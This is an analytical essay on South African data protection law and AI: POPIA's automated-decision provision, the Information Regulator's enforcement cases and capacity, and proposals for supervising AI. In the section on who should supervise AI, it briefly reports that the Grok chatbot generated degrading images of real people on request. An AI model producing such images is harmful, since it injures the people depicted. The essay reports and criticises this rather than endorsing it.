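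The best reply is that section 71 already comes close to this for contracts, because applicants can seldom contest a bank's refusal of a loan unless the information they receive shows why it refused. An explicit right would add more where the contract safeguards do not apply, such as when a clerk has approved the decision or a code governs it. The European judgment is an imperfect guide to those cases, because it applied a separate right of access to information about automated decisions.

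In *Prioritising Command-and-Control Over Collaborative Governance*, Bronstein (2022) doubts that individual remedies of this kind can do much. An applicant has to find information about the system, understand it and persuade an organisation that has far more power than she does. Some discrimination is also visible only in statistics about many people. Leipsig describes a 2019 complaint of this sort, in which the entrepreneur David Hansson said that Apple's credit card had given his wife a lower limit than his despite her better credit score. Apple's representatives could not explain the result. American regulators later cleared Apple and its partner bank, Goldman Sachs, of breaking fair lending laws. A good explanation might have settled the couple's complaint, but it could not have shown whether the system generally treated women worse.

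Bronstein would put more weight on data protection impact assessments, which the GDPR requires for high-risk processing. Before the processing starts, an organisation describes it, assesses the risks to people and sets out how it will reduce them. Bronstein's example is a 2020 English appeal judgment on South Wales Police's use of facial recognition. The force's assessment did not say how officers chose people for watch lists or where they could use the cameras, and the court found the force's use of the technology unlawful. The police had also failed to check the software for bias by race or sex.

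Both Bronstein and Leipsig say POPIA has no equivalent. This is true of the Act, but regulations made under it in 2018 require information officers to ensure that a personal information impact assessment takes place. That assessment concerns the eight conditions for lawful processing, which do not include section 71, so it only partly answers the criticism. A more general objection is that organisations write their own assessments and may treat them as paperwork. Bronstein accepts that businesses have used cooperative regulation to shape the rules in their favour, but thinks assessments at least give regulators and outside experts something to examine.

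POPIA relies more on prior authorisation. A credit bureau, for example, needs the Information Regulator's approval to process information for credit reporting unless a code of conduct covers its sector. The regulator has four weeks to decide whether to investigate further, and an investigation may take up to 13 more weeks. If the regulator misses a deadline, the organisation may assume it has approval. Bronstein calls this unsatisfactory because responsibility for the processing then appears to shift to the regulator. The regulator must rule on whether the processing is lawful, which is a different question from whether a scoring model is accurate or fair.

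### How much of the problem section 71 reaches

Provisions like section 71 are common in Africa, according to Davis and Trott. By March 2023, 38 African countries had data protection laws in force or in draft, and 30 of those laws contained a provision on automated decisions. Only Mauritius had legislation that dealt meaningfully with AI, and it applied only to financial services. Data protection law had become the default form of AI regulation, and Davis and Trott conclude that it does not sufficiently protect people against the privacy risks of AI.

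Besides pointing to the undefined terms in section 71, Davis and Trott argue that reusing information in AI systems strains purpose limitation and makes informed consent difficult. Pansy Tlakula, the long-time chair of the Information Regulator, has called POPIA and AI "frenemies" for similar reasons, according to Juta's *POPIA and AI Friends Frenemies or Future Partners*. Davis and Trott also ask what happens if an organisation shares de-identified records in which it cannot identify anyone but the recipient can. The Act refers to a "reasonably foreseeable" method of identification but does not specify whose abilities count.

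They are less convincing when they say it is unclear whether a fact that software infers, such as a shopper's gender, counts as new personal information. The Act's definition is probably broad enough to include such facts, as it includes credit scores. They are more persuasive on the practical problem that people cannot correct inferences they do not know about, and that a system that works with probabilities will make wrong inferences about some people.

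Asking companies whether and how automated processing uses one's information may not help. Davis and Trott cite research by the consultancy ALT Advisory, which found that some of the largest companies could not give meaningful answers. A bank that cannot trace how its system used an applicant's record will also struggle to explain why it refused them.

Better drafting could close some of these gaps. Davis and Trott's survey includes Benin, whose law requires organisations to tell people that an automated decision has been made and to explain its logic, significance and expected consequences. Organisations also need prior approval for automated processing that is likely to exclude people from a right, service or contract, and the law provides for a public list of the automated procedures in use. South Africa could adopt part of this model without amending POPIA, because the Act allows the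 Information Regulator to extend prior authorisation to other kinds of processing that carry a particular risk for people. These could include automated lending or recruitment. Each extension would give the regulator more applications to decide on time.

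## The Information Regulator and the supervision of AI

Chetty wrote about data regulators in 2011 and again fourteen years later. In March 2011 she pointed out that South Africans had a constitutional right to privacy, but no statute to put it into practice and no regulator to oversee organisations. The Bill that became POPIA would fill both gaps. She mentioned its planned "Information Protection Regulator" in one sentence and did not discuss what powers or money it would need.

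By April 2025 many African countries had such a regulator, and Chetty described these regulators as "at a point of existential reflection". She asked what their real mandate is for a person who wants access to the data economy, since they exist to uphold the rights to privacy and to information. She wrote that their work was "at a distance from the data activity we are seeing on the ground" and that they had to make their mandates clearer and more coherent to stay relevant.

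Chetty was writing about data regulators in general, and she named no country's regulator and gave no examples. The pairing of privacy with access to information fits South Africa's Information Regulator, which enforces both POPIA and PAIA. Whether her criticism applies to it depends on its powers and how it has used them.

### From complaint to fine

A complaint about an AI system would follow the same path as a complaint about spam. A person complains in writing, or the regulator opens an investigation or assessment on its own initiative. The regulator may try to settle the dispute, or refer it to its Enforcement Committee, which makes findings and recommends action. The regulator can then issue an enforcement notice. On 22 May 2026, for example, it served one on the Central Johannesburg TVET College, a public training college, after employees complained. According to the law firm Michalsons,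 this was the regulator's first of the year.

An enforcement notice can require an organisation to take specific steps by a deadline. As Michalsons' *POPIA enforcement notices* (2023) explains, the notice can also order the organisation to stop processing certain information, or to stop processing it for a particular purpose or in a particular way. This power may matter more for AI than any fine. If the regulator found a bank's automated loan refusals unlawful, it could order the bank to stop making them, which would probably cost a large bank more than the maximum fine of R10 million.

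The organisation can appeal against the notice to the High Court. If it ignores the notice, the regulator can serve an infringement notice, which carries the fine, or the case can go to prosecution, with a maximum sentence of ten years, according to ITWeb. An organisation that is fined may pay, arrange to pay in instalments or take the matter to court, according to Michalsons' *POPIA infringement notices* (2023).

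Pansy Tlakula, who chairs the regulator, sees a weakness in this sequence. At a media briefing on 31 August 2026, reported in Moonstone's *Information Regulator sounds alarm over data breaches*, she said that the regulator cannot fine an organisation that complies within the period set in the notice. A company could therefore break the law for years, comply within 90 days of getting caught, and pay no fine. The people affected could still sue, but few would find that worthwhile over a single refused loan.

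The regulator is considering imposing fines as soon as it finds non-compliance, as in European law, according to Werksmans' *The regulator is watching* (2026). The regulator also accepts that the present fines may be too low to deter repeat offenders. Immediate fines would suit AI cases better, because a model can turn away thousands of people before the regulator takes an interest, and the company can then quickly withdraw or replace it.

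### The enforcement record

At the briefing the regulator disclosed five fines, which Moonstone lists with their status:

| Organisation | Fine | Status at 31 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | R5 million | Before the courts |
| Department of Basic Education | R5 million | Set aside by the High Court; the regulator has approached the Supreme Court of Appeal |
| Blouberg Local Municipality | R500,000 | Reduced by a court to R250,000 |
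| Electoral Commission | R100,000 | Paid |
| Lancet Laboratories | R100,000 | Paid |

The original fines total R10.7 million, of which Moonstone reports that R200,000, less than 2%, has been paid. Mzekandaba (2026), in *POPIA grace period limits regulator's fines*, reported that Tlakula acknowledged the large fines had not materialised because public bodies had gone to court. When a department does pay a fine, public money only moves from one part of the state to another.

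In 2023 the Information Regulator fined the justice department for ignoring an enforcement notice. The fine was the first under POPIA, and three years later the case is still undecided. Fining the department took some independence, since the regulator then operated as a branch of it. The regulator became a separate public entity in March 2024, but its *2026/2027 Annual Performance Plan* (2026) still lists delays in the separation as a threat to its independence.

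Blouberg, a rural municipality in Limpopo, also ignored an enforcement notice. Moonstone reports that the municipality challenged the fine in court, while the Information Regulator (2026) said that it had itself gone to the High Court.

The education case matters most for AI, although it concerns newspapers. South African papers traditionally print the results of the final school examination, known as matric, with examination numbers instead of names. The regulator decided that this breached POPIA and ordered the department to stop. In December 2025 a full bench of the Pretoria High Court set aside the order and the fine, as the Information Regulator's *The Regulator to Study the Court Judgment* (2025) announced. According to the regulator's annual plan, the court held that publishing results this way did not involve personally identifiable information. The High Court refused leave to appeal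 in June 2026.

Companies that train models also often replace names with codes. If the judgment stands, they will cite it to argue that their coded records fall outside POPIA. The argument would be weaker for them than for the newspapers, because a hospital's or bank's coded file holds far more detail than a number and a mark. A ruling from the Supreme Court of Appeal could clarify when POPIA covers coded records, so the regulator has a good reason to pursue the case even though it has lost twice.

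The most recent case involves First National Bank (FNB). A fault in the bank's app exposed 88 home loan applications to 696 other customers, according to TechCentral's *Regulator hits FNB with R1-million Popia fine* (2026). Mzekandaba's *FNB issued with R1m fine for POPIA violation* (2026) reports that the exposed details included names, identity numbers and account numbers, and that a customer discovered and reported the fault. The regulator criticised both the bank's safeguards and its handling of repeated incidents, according to Bizcommunity's *FNB hit with R1m fine over customer data security*.

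The regulator served FNB with an enforcement notice and an infringement notice on the same day, 21 October 2026, according to Michalsons' *POPI and Data Protection*. That does not fit the sequence Tlakula had described seven weeks earlier, in which a fine follows only if the organisation ignores the first notice. A possible explanation is that the Act, in certain circumstances, makes serious or persistent mishandling of account numbers an offence even without an earlier notice. If the regulator relied on that offence, it can act faster against organisations that mishandle account numbers, but not against a recruiter whose software unlawfully rejects job applicants.

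### How far away is the regulator?

The other figures from the briefing give some support to Chetty's complaint about distance. Organisations had sent the regulator more than 8,000 data breach notifications, including over 1,220 since 1 April 2026, and it expected the year's total to pass 3,000. It had also received more than 3,800 complaints in the previous year, about a tenth of them over direct marketing. A handful of fines and enforcement notices is very little compared with the number of notifications and complaints.

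The cases the regulator chose to describe concerned security, marketing and the publication or misuse of records. Moonstone's long account of the briefing mentions no case about automated decisions or model training. The regulator is investigating or assessing Standard Bank, the retailer Pick n Pay and the caller identification app Truecaller, among others, and some of those inquiries may involve these issues. But five years after its enforcement powers began, it has issued no prominent decision on section 71 for companies to follow.

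A small budget explains part of this. In the 2024/25 financial year the regulator had R110.8 million, nearly three-quarters of it for staff. In the annual plan, Tlakula complains that private firms recruit the people the regulator has trained in data protection and security. The plan also lists a possible "inability to keep abreast with technologies, particularly AI" among the regulator's risks. Tlakula welcomes lawsuits because they produce judgments on POPIA, but they draw on the same budget, and the plan mentions settling some matters as one response.

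In a January 2026 interview with TechCentral, Mukelani Dimba, the regulator's acting executive for education and communication, made a criticism similar to the one Chetty had made from outside the regulator nine months earlier. He said the regulator had too few staff to meet demand, so cases took longer. He also said it had to stop being a "lawyer-centric institution" and hire data scientists, or regulation risked losing touch with the information economy. His account offers a plausible cause for the gap Chetty had described between regulation and the information economy.

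The regulator has started writing to organisations to demand proof that they comply, without waiting for a complaint, and has already found serious problems in some of them. For 2026/27 it also planned targeted assessments in high-risk sectors such as banking, and guidance on personal information impact assessments, according to Lifestyle and Tech's *South Africa data protection recent developments and enforcement trends* (2026). Organisations already have to carry out impact assessments, so good guidance could lead them to examine an AI system before they use it. Dimba also favours regulatory sandboxes, which Chetty's institute has been studying.

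Chetty's demand for clearer mandates fits the regulator's situation less well. POPIA already makes the regulator responsible for monitoring developments in computer technology, examining proposed laws and reporting to Parliament on whether people need more protection, which covers a good deal of AI policy. In its annual plan, the regulator does report confusion over who is accountable for the organisation, because POPIA makes the chief executive its accounting officer while the law on public finances gives authority to its members. This is a problem for the regulator, but people who bring complaints to it would hardly notice.

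The clearer mismatch is between the regulator's two laws. PAIA could help people find out which automated systems a government department uses and what records it holds about them. But if a department ignores an order to release records, the regulator cannot fine it and must open a criminal case against the responsible official, with police who may not know the offence exists. Only 417 of 853 public bodies filed their required PAIA reports for 2025/26. The regulator has asked Parliament for power to release records itself if an institution fails to comply with an order within 180 days. That power would bring the regulator closer to what Chetty wants for people who request access.

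### Who should supervise AI

At a webinar in May 2026, Tlakula argued that POPIA should remain the legal backbone of AI regulation in South Africa, with rules specific to AI added to it, according to the legal publisher Juta. She had earlier told a G20 task force on AI that data protection and access to information laws were pivotal, the Information Regulator (2025) reported. She thinks that AI needs governing and that its risks are no reason to reject it. She also criticised new laws and policies that mention POPIA in general terms without building privacy into their design.

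Her position has a practical advantage, because POPIA is in force and a new AI statute would take years. It also suits her institution, which would remain central to the supervision of AI. Still, in her foreword to the annual plan, Tlakula calls for amendments to both POPIA and PAIA to deal with AI, big data and the trade in personal information. She gives the example of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which at the start of 2026 produced degrading images of real people at users' request. POPIA is plainly relevant to such images, since they depict identifiable people, but an order from the Regulator may be hard to enforce against a foreign company.

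Several African governments are strengthening their data protection laws before writing AI laws. TechCabal's *Why African countries are using data protection laws as backdoor* describes a March 2026 study of seven countries by the Future of Privacy Forum. Angola, the clearest case, is revising its 2011 data protection law to cover credit scoring and automated decisions. Companies would have to explain the logic of those decisions and let people challenge them. The reasoning is that AI systems run on personal data, so a state that controls the data already has some control over the systems. A revised law can also rely on an existing regulator.

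The same article cites a 2025 audit of ten credit-scoring algorithms in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa, which found consistent bias against small businesses led by women. At one Nigerian lender, women had a 23% lower approval rate than men, although their repayment record was 17% better. Data protection law gives a regulator grounds to ask how the lender obtained and used its training data. But finding the bias requires comparing thousands of decisions, and the Information Regulator says it lacks the specialists for such work. Mercy King'Ori, who leads the forum's Africa office, concedes that data protection covers only part of digital governance and that most of the continent's regulators are still young and have limited capacity.

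Chetty partly agrees with the data-first approach, since she treated AI and data governance as inseparable in her July 2026 statement to the United Nations. But the safety tests and watermarks she has proposed would need rules outside data protection law, so she is unlikely to think data protection law is enough.

In March 2026 Cenfri, a South African think tank that works on financial inclusion, published *Reassessing the role of data protection authorities in Africa*. The paper argues that African states copied the European model of one law for every sector and one authority to enforce it, without the staff and money the model requires. South Africa's regulator is among the best resourced on the continent but still reports severe shortages. Lesotho passed its data protection law in 2011 and has not yet appointed a commission.

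Cenfri wants sector regulators to share the work of the data protection authorities. They could write and enforce rules for their own sectors under the data authority's oversight, get more freedom to interpret the general law, or help draft guidance. Financial regulators already know how lenders work, and in Britain the financial and data regulators run joint projects that include sandboxes for AI. Cenfri does not propose to abolish the data protection authorities, and a continental trade protocol obliges states to keep a general data protection law anyway.

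Sharing supervision with sector regulators is attractive in a case such as a refused loan, because a credit supervisor could compare a lender's approval rates across thousands of applicants, which a privacy lawyer with one complaint cannot do. But the South African precedent Cenfri cites is a reason for caution, because industry associations drafted the banking and credit bureau codes of conduct that the Information Regulator has now issued. Sector regulators can also mishandle data, and the National Credit Regulator is on the Information Regulator's list of bodies under investigation or assessment. A division of labour would therefore need a data authority strong enough to check its partners, and Cenfri finds that this capacity is missing.

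Europe is reconsidering the data protection model that African states copied. The European Commission has proposed to clarify that organisations may sometimes rely on legitimate interests when they use personal data to train and run AI, according to Juta's *Data Privacy Roundup for 2026 Q2* (2026). European data protection authorities have raised questions about the proposal. South Africa could adopt a similar rule, but POPIA already recognises legitimate interests, so the rule might change less than it appears to.

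In *The case against a light-touch AI policy for South Africa*, van Rooyen (2026) reports on a University of Cape Town doctoral thesis which argues that AI regulation should be enforceable and based on the constitution rather than on voluntary principles. The constitution protects equality, dignity and fair administrative action as well as privacy, so rules based on it could cover harms that POPIA misses, such as a scoring system that treats women worse as a group. But these rights are broad, and Parliament would still have to turn them into specific duties and choose a body to enforce them.

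Tlakula could accept such binding rules, since she wants AI-specific law alongside POPIA. The harder disagreement is over who should apply that law. A single authority for data and AI would give complainants one place to go, but the Information Regulator cannot take on that role with its present staff. Supervision by sector would make more expertise available, but a person refused a loan, a job and a grant by three systems might have to complain to three regulators.

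### The draft AI policy

Cabinet approved the government's draft national AI policy for public comment. The communications department released it on 9 April 2026, and it appeared in the Government Gazette the next day, with comments due by 10 June. On 26 April the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft because its reference list contained fictitious sources, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). He said the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had damaged the draft's credibility. At the May webinar Tlakula used the episode as an example of AI risk, because an AI tool had reportedly invented the references.

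Cabinet approved the withdrawal of the AI policy in June. Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, a minister in the presidency, said the rework would ensure the policy set national standards for the ethical use of AI (SAnews, *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy*, 2026). In September Malatsi promised a new draft by March (Schutters, *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*, 2026). The redraft is due before cabinet by March 2027, months later than the government first promised, and public comment will begin only after that (van Rooyen, *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*, 2026).

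Parliament has grown impatient with the redraft of the AI policy. In November 2026, the officials responsible for it told Parliament's communications committee that they had no mandate to brief members on it, and members are weighing a dedicated AI Act (Whitehead, 2026, *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*). President Cyril Ramaphosa has promised a national AI action plan within 90 days, according to a 24 November report (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africa to Draft National AI Action Plan in 90 Days*). If both timetables hold, the plan will be ready by about late February, possibly before cabinet has seen the policy that the plan would presumably carry out.

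The regulator's membership may also change in the meantime. Parliament invited nominations in August 2026, and the President appoints the members. Under POPIA, they examine draft laws and policies that affect personal information, so in 2027 they could tell Parliament whether they have the staff to do the work the new policy assigns them.
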